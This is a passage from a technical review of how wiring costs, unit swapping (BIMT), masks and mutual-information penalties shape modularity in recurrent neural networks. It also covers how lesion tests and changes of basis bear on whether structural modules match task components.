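A search might find better divisions of the grid, so its maximum Q could be higher. Even so, local wiring raises Q by 0.14 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, although the network performs no task. An L1 penalty doesn't favour short connections, so a network trained with one should be closer to the random column. We would therefore expect a higher Q in seRNNs than in L1 networks from geometry alone, and the effect size of 1.07 can't distinguish real modules from an arbitrary division of local wiring. Distinguishing them would require a null model that preserves connection lengths.

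Beyh and colleagues built a control for geometry, but they used it to test how well the networks predicted brain activity. They randomly rotated the map of the brain, which kept neighbouring units roughly close together but put them in the wrong places relative to the inputs and outputs. They then retrained 1,000 networks on 200 such maps. Networks with the true map predicted brain activity 5.5 standard deviations better than chance, compared with 3.4 for networks with rotated maps. A large part of the effect therefore came from having a smooth geometry, whether or not the map was the true one.

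The same control would be less informative for a seRNN whose inputs and outputs involve all units. The units in such a network start out interchangeable, so swapping their positions only relabels them, and the retrained networks should look the same on average. Positions matter for the task only when the designer ties some of them to particular inputs or outputs.

The results across tasks also suggest that geometry produces the modularity. Because seRNNs were more modular than L1 networks on both tasks, Sheeran and colleagues infer that the structure comes from the constraints in the loss, not from the task. This makes the finding more general for a neuroscientist. But if much the same modularity appears whatever the network has to compute, an investigator has little reason to expect the modules to correspond to the components of a particular task.

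## Moving units during training

In a seRNN, a group of cooperating units has to form from units that already lie close together. This doesn't restrict the network at the start of training, when the units are interchangeable. But units take on roles as the network learns, and two units that come to depend on each other may lie at opposite ends of the grid. Gradient descent can weaken the connection between them or keep it despite the penalty for its length. It can't move either unit, because the positions are constants in the loss.

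In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which combines a wiring cost with occasional swaps of two units' positions.

### Why gradient descent gets stuck

In principle, gradient descent could transfer a unit's job to a spare unit in a better place. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a signal through a weight of 1 and passes it on through another weight of 1, and both connections have length 5. Their wiring cost is 10. A spare unit lies at a distance of only 1 from the same two partners, so it could do the job at a cost of 2. To carry a fraction s of the signal, the spare unit needs two weights whose product is s. The cheapest choice is √s for each, while the old unit keeps √(1 − s) for each. During the transfer, the wiring cost is

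2(5√(1 − s) + √s).

This starts at 10, rises to 10.2 when s is about 0.04, and then falls to 2. The rise is small, but gradient descent can't move the weights away from the starting point. While both weights of the spare unit are zero, changing only one of them doesn't affect the output, so the task loss has zero gradient for both, and the penalty keeps them at zero. Liu, Gan and Tegmark found long connections left over in this way in a network they trained with a wiring cost but without swaps.

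### The swapping step

BIMT interrupts gradient descent at regular intervals, every 200 steps in their experiments, and does the following:

1. Score each unit by the sum of its absolute incoming and outgoing weights.
2. Select the k units with the highest scores.
3. For each selected unit, calculate the wiring cost that would result from trading places with each other unit in its layer.
4. Make the swap that lowers the cost most, or leave the unit in place if no swap lowers it.

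They set k to 6 or 30. With 400 units and k = 30, each round tests about 12,000 swaps, but the units can be arranged in about 10⁸⁶⁸ ways. The search can therefore miss an improvement that requires several units to move at once.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark described the method for feedforward networks. In an RNN, all hidden units belong to one layer, so any two can trade places. Let V_ij = |W_ij| + |W_ji| be the total weight between units i and j. Swapping units a and b changes the wiring cost by

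Σ_k (V_ak − V_bk)(D_bk − D_ak),

where k runs over all the other units. The connection between a and b doesn't enter the sum because its length stays the same.

Take the badly arranged line of four units again, with units 1, 2, 3 and 4 at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6. Unit 1 works with unit 3, and unit 2 with unit 4, so both pairs are 5 apart. The possible swaps for unit 2 have these results:

| Swap | Wiring cost afterwards |
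|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| 2 and 1 | 12.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 12.0 |

BIMT swaps units 2 and 3. Unit 1 contributes (0 − 0.8)(5 − 1) = −3.2 to the change in cost and unit 4 contributes (1.6 − 0)(1 − 5) = −6.4, so the swap lowers the cost by 9.6.

The swap doesn't change what the network computes, because each unit keeps all its weights. If φ is the identity, as before, and units 1, 2 and 3 start at 1 and unit 4 at 0, their activities after one step are 0.9, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. With readout weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the output is 0.9 + 0 + 2.7 + 3.2 = 6.8. After the swap, the activities from left to right are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0.8, and the readout weights are 1, 3, 2 and 4, so the output is still 6.8. In a program that stores units by position, the swap only relabels the units. Here it produces the reordered table that first made the two blocks visible.

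Q doesn't depend on the order of the units either, so a swap can't make W more modular. It changes only the wiring cost of each weight. After the swap, the connections between units 2 and 4 have a fifth of their previous wiring cost, while a connection between units 1 and 2 would have five times its previous wiring cost. Any gain in structural modularity has to come from the training that follows.

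### Why units trade places

A wiring cost would not restrict connections if the units could move freely. Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* that if distance is only a cost, all units would probably drift to the centre. With every unit at the same point, the wiring cost is zero for any W. BIMT prevents this because each place on the grid holds one unit.

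Another approach makes the positions determine the weights. Erb, Boccato and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions*, set the size of each weight to 1 divided by the distance between the two units it connects, and trained the positions. Moving one unit therefore changes all its weights and what the network computes. Their feedforward network recognized 92.2 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 97.5 percent for an ordinary network with the same number of units but about 150 times as many trainable parameters.

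### What swapping adds

Most of the evidence for BIMT comes from feedforward networks. In one test by Liu, Gan and Tegmark, a network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from four inputs. BIMT split the network into two separate parts, one for each formula. On another problem, they compared BIMT's components and judged by eye that distance weighting and swaps together gave the simplest network. The journal version, *Seeing Is Believing*, also reports that BIMT gave the highest modularity score on all its test problems.

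Separate parts can still depend on each other for a correct answer. On the task of adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 59, BIMT produced three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. Liu, Gan and Tegmark think the modules vote on the answer.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tested swapping on its own more thoroughly. They trained small feedforward networks to move an agent around a grid, with distance weighting, swaps, both or neither. They measured each module's isolation, the share of the connection weight touching the module that stays inside it. They also compared the modules found from the weights with those found from correlated activity. Distance weighting and swaps both made modules more isolated, though less so when the penalty was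 strong. Only distance weighting improved the match between the two sets of modules.

Swapping thus helped form structural modules but did not help turn them into functional modules. Soligo and colleagues suggest that swapping preserves important connections by shortening them. They introduced the penalty only after a fifth of the training, when the network already had connections worth keeping.

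### Twenty tasks on a grid

Liu and colleagues applied BIMT to recurrent networks in *Growing Brains*. They placed the 400 hidden units on a 20 by 20 grid and trained them on the 20 cognitive tasks by minimizing

L + λ(‖W‖₁ + ‖W_in‖₁ + ‖W_out‖₁ + ‖b‖₁ + ‖b_o‖₁ + A Σ_ij |W_ij| D_ij),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The main experiment used λ = 10⁻⁵ and A = 1. Because the L1 terms cover the input and output weights too, the penalty discourages the loophole for one-way connections.

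The distance D_ij is the number of rows plus the number of columns between two units, scaled so that the grid has sides of about 1. Neighbours are 0.05 apart and opposite corners are 1.9 apart. The penalty per unit of recurrent weight is λ(1 + D_ij), where 1 + D_ij ranges from 1.05 for neighbours to 2.9 for opposite corners. This penalty is therefore 2.8 times as large for the longest connection as for the shortest. Under a pure wiring cost on the grid of Achterberg and colleagues, the ratio is 6.4.

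By the end of training, only about 100 units were important, meaning that each one's task variances added up to more than 0.001. They lay in the middle of the grid because of the wiring cost: a central place is on average 0.5 from the other places, compared with 0.95 for a corner. The active units crowded together as closely as the limit of one unit per place allowed.

Units from the same functional cluster also lay close together. The permutation test with 10,000 shuffled copies confirmed this on both measures, isolated units and cluster size, for networks trained with BIMT, but not for those trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty.

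Liu and colleagues then compared accuracy with sparsity at different penalty strengths, and repeated the experiment with the units on a line and with a harder set of 84 tasks:

| Tasks | Arrangement of units | Spatial clusters with BIMT | Accuracy for a given sparsity, compared with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 by 20 grid | Yes | Better |
| 20 | Line | Yes | Similar |
| 84 | Line | Yes | Similar |

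On the grid, BIMT did better on both measures of sparsity, the number of active units and the total length of the connections. BIMT has a built-in advantage on the second measure because an L1 penalty ignores length. The advantage in active units is more informative, but it appeared only for the easier tasks on the grid. The other two results support the more modest claim that BIMT arranges units by function without reducing accuracy more than an L1 penalty does.

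### Neighbours without boundaries

The comparison with L1 networks is little evidence of whether the clusters are separate. An L1 penalty does not depend on position, so an L1 network should look like its shuffled copies however modular it is. Applying only the swapping step to a trained L1 network would move units with similar functions closer together if they were strongly connected, and the network might then pass the spatial test. But its weights, its Q and the effect of removing any group would not change.

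Comparing BIMT with the same penalty without swaps would be more useful, but Liu and colleagues compared it only with an L1 penalty and with no penalty. They also didn't report Q or remove clusters to see which tasks the network then performed worse on.

The connection lengths are a reason for doubt. Weights generally decreased with distance, but there was a second peak of relatively strong connections at a distance of about 0.6. Liu and colleagues think these probably connect different modules. That distance is 12 steps on the grid. If the 100 important units filled a 10 by 10 square, its opposite corners would be 18 steps apart, so these connections would span much of the active area. At A = 1, their wiring cost is only about 1.5 times that of connections between neighbours.

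If the second peak consists of connections between modules, the clusters may not work independently. Removing these connections might do little harm or a lot, depending on the norm of their weights and on how long each cluster retains its activity.

### Tasks that need no connections between units

*Growing Brains* acknowledges another difficulty, which is that the 20 tasks don't require connections between hidden units. Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) had discovered this in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*. A network in which each hidden unit was connected only to itself learned the tasks faster than a fully connected network and reached the same final accuracy.

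A linear unit of this kind follows h(t+1) = w h(t) + b(t), where w is the weight of its self-connection and b(t) is its total input. If w is near 0, the unit holds only its latest input. If w is near 1, it adds up everything it has received. The trained self-connections fell into these two groups. Removing the units with small weights had no effect, while removing those with large weights reduced performance to chance on every task except two that need no memory. The network solved the tasks by adding the signal for the current task to the stimuli and reading out the sum.

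Even so, clustering by task variance found 12 functional groups in this network. They can't have come from connections between units, because there were none. Khona and colleagues traced them to the input weights, because those carrying signals for related tasks were already correlated. The functional clusters in a BIMT network could have the same origin.

But their arrangement in space needs a different explanation. If each unit connected only to itself, the wiring cost would be zero in any arrangement, so no swap would lower it. The patches therefore suggest that BIMT networks used connections between units and that these connections were related to function, but they don't show that the tasks required these connections.

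The 84 tasks, called Mod-Cog, were designed to require such connections. Khona and colleagues kept the original 20 and added two kinds of variation:

- In 24 new tasks, the network must shift its answer clockwise or anticlockwise by an amount that depends on the length of the delay. These come from the 12 original tasks that have a delay, with one version for each direction.
- In 40 new tasks, the answer must keep moving around the circle in one direction or the other. These come from all 20 original tasks.

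Units with only self-connections never exceeded 50 percent accuracy on Mod-Cog, even with about six times as many units as the original tasks needed. BIMT still produced spatial clusters on Mod-Cog, which is therefore stronger evidence than the result on the original 20 tasks.

### Masks fixed before training

Khona and colleagues found a simpler way to get local wiring. They placed units on a square grid and allowed connections only up to a distance d. After each training step, they multiplied W by a fixed mask that set all longer connections to zero, so there were no long connections for swaps to remove.

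These networks learned Mod-Cog faster than the alternatives:

| Network | Nonzero recurrent weights | Accuracy after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 units, local mask with d = 6 | 282,000 | 79.9% |
| 2,500 units, local mask with d = 10 | 792,000 | 81.5% |
| 676 units, fully connected | 457,000 | 69% |
| 2,500 units, fully connected | 6,250,000 | 71% |
| 2,500 units, best L1 penalty of four | 687,000 | 73% |

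Most of the benefit seems to come from sparsity, since random masks with the same number of connections per unit did almost as well. Faster learning is therefore weak evidence that local wiring divides a task into useful parts. The local mask also has the same pattern across the grid, except at the edges, so it doesn't create boundaries between modules.

### Recurrent networks since 2023

No known study from 2025 or 2026 applies BIMT to recurrent networks. Song observed in 2025 that work on connection costs, including BIMT, had mostly used feedforward networks. Newer studies of recurrent networks either move units differently or leave them in place.

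Mészáros and colleagues used gradient descent to move the units of spiking recurrent networks in which signals take longer to travel between units that are further apart. Distance is therefore useful for timing, even though it is penalized. They trained 128 hidden units to recognize spoken digits and applied the distance penalty only to the weights, so the positions changed only to improve the timing. Modularity rose steadily with the strength of this penalty. Units that responded to similar sound frequencies ended up close together, but in many networks the preferred frequency changed gradually from place to place. The permutation test doesn't distinguish such a gradual change from separate patches. Mészáros and colleagues say that the functions of their clusters remain unclear, possibly because the task was too simple.

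Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, kept units at the measured positions of neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse. Their networks started with weights based on the recorded activity of those neurons, a shuffled version of these weights, or ordinary random weights. With a penalty on distance and communicability, all three kinds reached a modularity Q of about 0.4 to 0.5. The first two also performed about equally well. Starting with related units close together brought no obvious gain in modularity or accuracy, which casts some doubt on how much a network with fixed positions would gain from swapping units.

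## Whether the modules match the parts of the task

Wiring costs, pruning and swaps can all leave W with groups of densely interconnected units. These groups are more useful to an investigator if each does one job, because a plot of W then also shows roughly how the network divides its work.

### Predicting what a lesion will do

A convincing test starts with a prediction. The investigator finds the modules from W, works out what each one does from its inputs, outputs and behaviour in isolation, and writes down which tasks should fail without it. The investigator then removes the module to check the prediction.

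Suppose a network has learned four tasks, and W contains a module A that seems to hold a stimulus after it has disappeared and a module B that seems to compare two inputs. If these descriptions are correct, removing the modules should have the following effects:

| Module removed | Respond at once | Respond after a delay | Compare two simultaneous stimuli | Compare two stimuli across a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
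| A (storage) | Intact | Fails | Intact | Fails |
| B (comparison) | Intact | Intact | Fails | Fails |

The delayed response and the simultaneous comparison form a double dissociation. The immediate response is a control, since failure on it would suggest general damage. The delayed comparison alone couldn't distinguish the two modules, just as the seRNNs' single task couldn't distinguish goal from choice.

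The lesion test is informative about W only if the modules are derived from W itself. Yang and colleagues grouped units by task variance, so their lesions didn't test whether blocks of W have separate functions.

### Two blocks and two digits

A simpler question is whether each block does a different job in a network whose blocks are already known. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built the blocks in by hand, as two modules of n units each in a recurrent network. Every unit connects to every other unit in its own module, but only a fraction p of the n² possible connections between the modules exist in each direction.

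The network receives two handwritten digits for two to five time steps and must output one of them. The correct choice depends on whether the digits have the same parity (both even or both odd). In the main experiment, each module has 25 units, receives only one of the digits and has its own readout. The module whose readout produces the largest value determines the answer.

This task suits a division of labour. Each module can identify its own digit and needs only one bit from the other module, namely whether the other digit is even or odd.

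Because the modules are equal in size, a fraction f = p/(1 + p) of all connections runs between them, and the earlier formula gives

Q = 1/2 − p/(1 + p) = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

For modules of 25 units, this means:

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.484 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 208 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 625 | 1 | 0 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

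- **Probing.** They froze the trained network and trained a separate classifier to identify a digit from the state of one module.
- **Ablation.** They trained a new readout to identify the digits from both modules, then silenced one module and measured the loss of accuracy.
- **Correlation.** They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's states remained.

Each measure gives a score for every pair of module and digit, rescaled so that 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A module's specialization is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The network's specialization is half the absolute difference between the two modules' specializations. Suppose a probe reading one module identifies the first digit 95 percent of the time and the second 55 percent of the time. Chance is 10 percent, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.50. If the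 other module has these scores reversed, the network's specialization is 0.44. It would be 0 if both modules carried both digits equally well, or if both specialized equally in the same digit.

On all three measures, networks with a Q above 0.4 specialized only weakly, and specialization rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum of 0.5. Béna and Goodman conclude that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialization, even in a setting that seems ideal for it.

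Part of the sharp rise comes from how Q changes with the number of connections between modules. Increasing that number from 1 to 69 lowers Q only from 0.498 to 0.40, although 69 connections can carry far more than the single bit the task requires. When Béna and Goodman plotted specialization against p on a logarithmic scale, the decline was more gradual. Their Q also ignores the connections' trained weights, so a few very strong connections could link the modules closely while Q stayed near its maximum. In such networks, the number and strength of the connections between modules are a better guide than Q.

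The ablation measure differs from the lesion test in the table of predictions because it replaces the readout the network learned for its task with a new one. It therefore shows where information about a digit is available. A module may carry information about the other digit only because its connections deliver it, without using that information. The module would then look less specialized than its contribution to the answer is.

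The training also didn't penalize connections, including those between modules. Under an L1 penalty or a wiring cost, a connection remains only if it lowers the task loss enough to offset the penalty. Blocks that form this way could therefore match the task more closely than blocks imposed in advance. Béna and Goodman's result doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that a high Q isn't enough to show it.

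### Separable inputs and scarce resources

Béna and Goodman then varied the digits, the size of the modules, the number of connections and the architecture. The modules specialized only when the digits were separable. When the two digits were often equal, knowing one revealed much about the other, and specialization disappeared. Specialization was stronger when the modules received letters from two different sets, because learning to recognize one set then helped less with the other.

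Modules also specialized more when resources were scarce, but which resource mattered most depended on which digits each module received. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules had the largest effect, because a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mainly on the number of units per module, appearing when a module became too small to identify both digits by itself.

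Modules also specialized more when they shared a readout than when they competed to give the answer. Under competition, one module often made the decisions and therefore carried information about both digits, while the other supplied it with context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, although their measures don't detect it. Adding a narrow layer of five units before the readout increased specialization, possibly because it left less of the computation to the readout.

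Most of the training methods start from ordinary RNNs, in which every unit can receive every input and contribute to every output. The modular architecture most similar to these is the one in which both modules receive both digits and share a readout. Its modules specialize only when there are too few units for both to do the same work. A network with many spare units doesn't have this limit, so densely connected groups in its W are weaker evidence of separate jobs.

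Specialization also changed within a trial. Béna and Goodman allowed the modules to communicate from a chosen time step. With many connections, specialization fell as soon as communication began. It then stayed at the lower level if the inputs were constant, but kept falling if they were noisy, since every step brought new information worth exchanging. When the digits appeared at random times, both modules first specialized on whichever digit was visible.

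The effect of a lesion can therefore depend on its timing. Removing a module before the exchange could eliminate the only record of its digit, but removing it afterwards might do little harm if the other module already has the information it needs. Silencing a module for the whole trial shows only the combined effect. Silencing it during one stage at a time would test a more precise prediction.

### Separating the activity directly

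Instead of changing the wiring and hoping that the function follows, a designer can penalize shared information between groups of units. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, divided the hidden units of an RNN into two equal groups and trained it to minimize

L + λ_reg L_reg + λ_I Î,

where L is the task loss, L_reg is half the sum of the squared weights, and Î is an estimate of the mutual information between the groups. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. If both groups store the same random bit, they share one bit of information. If each stores an independent bit, they share none. The designers chose which units belong to which group but not what each group should do.

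They estimated the mutual information with a second neural network, T, which gives a score to a pair of group states. The estimate is

Î = (average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

A real pair contains the states of both groups at the same moment, and a shuffled pair combines states from different moments. If the groups are independent, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution. The highest possible estimate is then zero, because the average of T can never exceed the logarithm of the average of e^T over the same distribution. If the groups depend on each other, T can be trained to give real pairs higher scores, which makes the estimate positive. The second network is trained to raise the estimate, while the RNN is trained to lower it. The second network took 20 training steps for each step of the RNN.

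One task required the RNN to remember two independent bits, which short pulses on four input channels switched on or off. Networks trained with and without the mutual-information penalty succeeded in all 20 runs, with no significant difference in error. Most units responded to both bits without the penalty, while each group of units tended to follow one bit when the penalty was used.

In the other task, a gated network received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to separate them. Tomoda and colleagues calculated Q for the two predefined groups, once from the correlations between units and once from the absolute recurrent weights (structural Q). The last column below shows the share of weight between the groups, calculated from the average structural Q by assuming that each group has half the total weight.

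| Task | Penalties | Q from correlations | Q from weights | Weight between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit memory | Mutual information and squared weights | 0.30 | 0.11 | 39% |
| Signal separation | Mutual information and squared weights | 0.38 | 0.09 | 41% |
| Signal separation | Mutual information only | 0.38 | 0.01 | 49% |

Chance would put 50 percent of the weight between the groups. In the last row, the groups' activity is clearly separate while the recurrent weights show almost no sign of it. An investigator who looked for blocks in these weights would miss the division altogether. (The structural Q for the gated network covers only one of its three recurrent matrices, so the other two could contain more structure.)

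In the memory task, the input and output weights were a better guide to a group's function than the recurrent weights. Tomoda and colleagues report a separation index for each, which is the difference between the weight connecting groups to their preferred bits and the weight connecting them to the other bits, divided by the total. The index averaged 0.62 for the inputs and 0.53 for the outputs, so 81 percent of the input weight and 76 percent of the output weight connected a group to its preferred bit. Only about 61 percent of the recurrent weight stayed within a group. Predictions of what a module does should therefore use W_in and W_out as well as W.

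In half of the memory runs, W developed no clear blocks. In one of these runs, one group handled both bits while the other lost most of its connections and produced little more than noise. The noisy group shares almost no information with the other, so this solution also satisfies the penalty. It is a poor outcome for interpretability because the processing of the two bits remains entangled in one group.

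Tomoda and colleagues found that in the ten memory-task runs that developed clear structure, Q from correlations rose quickly within the first 300 training steps, while Q from weights increased more gradually. The signal-separation networks showed the same order. Tomoda and colleagues infer that functional specialization precedes structural reorganization and probably drives it.

The order may be partly a consequence of the method. The mutual-information penalty acts on activity and can be satisfied without any blocks in W. The squared-weight penalty then removes weights that the separated groups no longer use, which takes longer. A wiring cost acts on W from the start, so it could produce the opposite order. Beyh and colleagues found something similar in their brain-shaped networks, where the wiring took on its spatial pattern before accuracy improved.

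The functional evidence here is also correlational, with no lesion experiments. In the memory task, one would expect removing one group to erase one bit and leave the other intact. The two bits never interact, so the task could be solved with fully separate blocks, yet even with both penalties a large share of the weight ran between the groups. It is unclear from the correlations whether those connections matter.

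### Components that several tasks share

In the examples so far, each module would ideally handle one digit or one bit. When a network learns many related tasks, the useful units of function may instead be components that several tasks share. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained RNNs on 15 tasks similar to those of Yang and colleagues and studied how the networks' states change over time.

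Their analysis starts from fixed points, states that the network would hold forever if its input stayed constant. Nearby states may move towards a fixed point, which makes it useful for memory, or away from it, which can separate two choices. The networks remembered a direction using a ring of fixed points, with one position for each direction. Driscoll and colleagues call such a set of fixed points, together with the movement of nearby states, a dynamical motif.

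To find out whether two tasks share a motif, they mixed the inputs that tell the network which task to perform:

u_α = (1 − α) u_A + α u_B.

Driscoll and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and located the fixed points at each step. If a fixed point moved smoothly from its place in task A to its place in task B, they counted it as shared. If the relevant fixed point jumped, the tasks probably use different motifs. They acknowledge that the method can miss a shared motif, because another path between the two inputs might have connected the fixed points.

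They applied this to a network that performed two memory tasks. One required a response towards the remembered stimulus and the other a response in the opposite direction. While the stimulus was visible, the network used different fixed points for the two tasks, which sent its state to different places. It then used the same ring in both tasks to store the direction and to respond. The network therefore needed only one memory, because in the second task it reversed the direction before storing it.

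In the networks trained on 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues calculated task variance separately for each stage of a task, such as the stimulus, the delay and the response. Groups of units were active in stages that required similar computations. One group varied mainly in responses based on memory, and another in responses to a stimulus that had just appeared. Two categorization tasks shared a pair of stable fixed points that stored the category, while tasks that required an exact direction shared a ring. But a task with a delayed response away from the stimulus and one with an immediate response towards it used separate motifs during the stimulus.

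A shortage of units is unlikely to explain why networks share components instead of having separate copies. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by training networks that were nearly ten times as large and had no noise, and these still shared motifs.

Their lesions come close to the test by prediction, because the damage matched a component of the task and, for the delayed response, the stage that required it. Silencing a group of units that varied strongly during memory-based responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In the two memory tasks, it disrupted the fixed points during the response but not during the stimulus. Silencing a group associated with responses away from the stimulus had little effect on the fixed points and activity in tasks with responses towards the stimulus.

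These results are strong evidence of functional modules for shared components. They don't show that each group of units is a block of W, because the groups were identified from the units' activity. The boundaries between groups also depended on a clustering threshold that Driscoll and colleagues describe as arbitrary and that sometimes merged different clusters.

Brains seem to share components in a similar way. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, 2025) recorded neural activity in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. They found that the same subspaces of activity represented the relevant information in several tasks.

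### The same operation learned twice

Other networks fail to reuse an operation even when reuse looks easy. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules among individual weights, because two functions can share a unit and still use different weights. They trained a network, then froze its weights and learned a mask that keeps or removes each one. Training the mask on one part of the task, with a penalty for keeping weights, leaves the weights that this part needs. Inverting the mask removes those weights, so they could test what the rest of the network can do.

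One of their tasks was to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, and give each sum modulo 100. Each pair had its own input and output units. The network was an LSTM, and in one version it received the pairs one after the other, so it could have used the same weights for both. The accuracies were:

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
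| All except those for a + b | 4% | 96% |
| Only those for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for c + d | 99% | 3% |

A random answer would be right 1 percent of the time, so this is an almost perfect double dissociation. Part of it is unavoidable, because the weights needed for a + b include those that bring in a and b, and removing these alone would ruin the sum. The fact that the LSTM could still compute c + d is more informative, because it shows that the LSTM had learned addition a second time in other weights.

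Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output units for both operations. Here the two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the hidden layers. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation and tested the network on the other, an LSTM tended to produce invalid answers, while a feedforward network tended to perform the operation whose weights remained. The researchers take this as a sign that the two operations were more intertwined in the LSTM.

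They compare the experiments and conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that reuse is difficult because a network must first convert information from different sources into the same form, using the same kind of weights that perform the computation.

This helps reconcile their results with those of Driscoll and colleagues, whose 15 tasks all used the same stimulus and output channels. Those networks didn't have to route information from separate places to a common memory. But common channels can't be the whole explanation, since only some of the tasks shared motifs.

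A network's components may also differ from the ones an investigator would name. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They then trained a mask on a restricted set of commands, in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other actions appeared in combinations. These examples still contained all the rules, so the mask should have kept the weights that implement them. But it removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and the network did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The network seems to have had weights for particular combinations rather than a part for "jump" and a part for "twice". If so, a lesion test based on the rules would fail because it assumes the wrong components, even if the network had clean modules of another kind.

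### Why reuse works against separate blocks

Duplication lets tasks occupy separate blocks of W, because each task has its own copy of the components it needs. When several tasks reuse one memory, each of them needs connections to it, so nonzero weights link all of these tasks through the memory and W can't have an exact, separate block for each one.

For example, suppose five tasks each need 20 units of their own and a memory of 30 units. Each group is fully connected, and a tenth of the possible connections between a task's own units and the memory are present in each direction. Every connection has weight 1.

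| | A memory for each task | One shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 250 | 130 |
| Recurrent weights, and L1 penalty on W | 7,100 | 3,500 |
| Modules used to calculate Q | The five tasks | The five tasks' own units, and the memory |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The shared memory halves the L1 penalty but lowers Q from 0.80 to 0.62, so penalising weights can favour the less separated arrangement. Under a wiring cost, the result also depends on distance. A central memory needs longer connections to distant tasks, so beyond some distance separate copies have the lower wiring cost. An investigator who wants one block per task could use a wiring cost to encourage copies, but would then have to explain five memories instead of one.

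Scarcity made networks less likely to do the same work twice, both in Béna and Goodman's experiments and in those of Csordás and colleagues. Béna and Goodman's small modules specialized in different digits. In another experiment by Csordás and colleagues, a feedforward network that learned a series of similar image tasks shared many weights between them only when free weights ran out. Scarcity therefore separates the parts of a task when they differ, but makes tasks share any part they have in common.

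A network that does each piece of work only once would suit an investigator who looks for components instead of whole tasks. In lesion tests, removing the shared memory should impair all five tasks, while removing one task's own units should impair only that task. But the memory can't be studied in isolation, because it exchanges signals with five groups and the earlier error bound for cutting blocks apart is loosest for memories.

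## Modules that do not line up with single units

Plotting W or lesioning single units can reveal a module only if the module consists of whole units. But two computations can be completely separate even when every unit takes part in both, and linear networks are the clearest example of this.

### Changing the basis of a linear network

If φ is the identity, the update rule is h(t+1) = W h(t) + W_in u(t) + b. Choose any invertible matrix R and describe the state by g = R h. (Textbooks often call such a matrix Q, but here Q is the modularity score.) Multiplying the update rule by R and substituting h = R⁻¹g gives

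g(t+1) = R W R⁻¹ g(t) + R W_in u(t) + R b,

and the readout becomes W_out R⁻¹ g(t+1) + b_o. This is another linear network of the same size, and from the corresponding starting state it gives the same outputs for every input. If R is a permutation matrix, it only renumbers the units. Any other R mixes or rescales them, and mixing can hide the blocks.

Take two units that don't influence each other, a slow memory with a self-connection of 0.9 and a fast one with 0.5. A rotation by 45 degrees,

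R = (1/√2) [1, −1; 1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows, changes the recurrent weights as follows:

| | Original, from 1 | Original, from 2 | Rotated, from 1 | Rotated, from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| to 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If both memories start at 1, the original units go to 0.9 and 0.5, then to 0.81 and 0.25. The rotated units start at 0 and 1.41, then go to 0.28 and 0.99, then to 0.40 and 0.75. The slow memory is now 0.71 times the sum of the two rotated units' activities, which still gives 0.9 and then 0.81. The fast memory is 0.71 times the difference between them, with the first activity subtracted from the second.

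Lesioning one rotated unit would mislead an investigator. With unit 1 held at zero, both readouts give 0.7 after one step and 0.49 after two, which is too low for the slow memory and too high for the fast one. Each unit seems to serve both memories, and neither memory seems to have its own module. Removing the difference between the two units' activities would instead erase the fast memory and leave the slow one intact. In a linear network with eight blocks of 50 units, a random rotation would fill all 160,000 entries of W and hide the blocks just as thoroughly.

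### What the activation function changes

A nonlinear φ restricts this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. If x is the total input to the units, the next state is φ(x), or Rφ(x) in the new coordinates. The transformed network is an ordinary RNN with the same activation function only if Rφ(x) = φ(Rx) for every x.

For ReLU, requiring Rφ(x) = φ(Rx) for every x rules out any mixing of units. Let x have a 1 in position j, −c in position k and zeros elsewhere, with c ≥ 0. ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, so row i of Rφ(x) is R_ij. Row i of φ(Rx) is R_ij − cR_ik, or zero if that is negative. Setting c = 0 shows that R_ij can't be negative. If R_ij and R_ik were both positive, any c above zero would make the second expression smaller than the first. Each row of R can therefore have only one nonzero entry, so R can only reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors.

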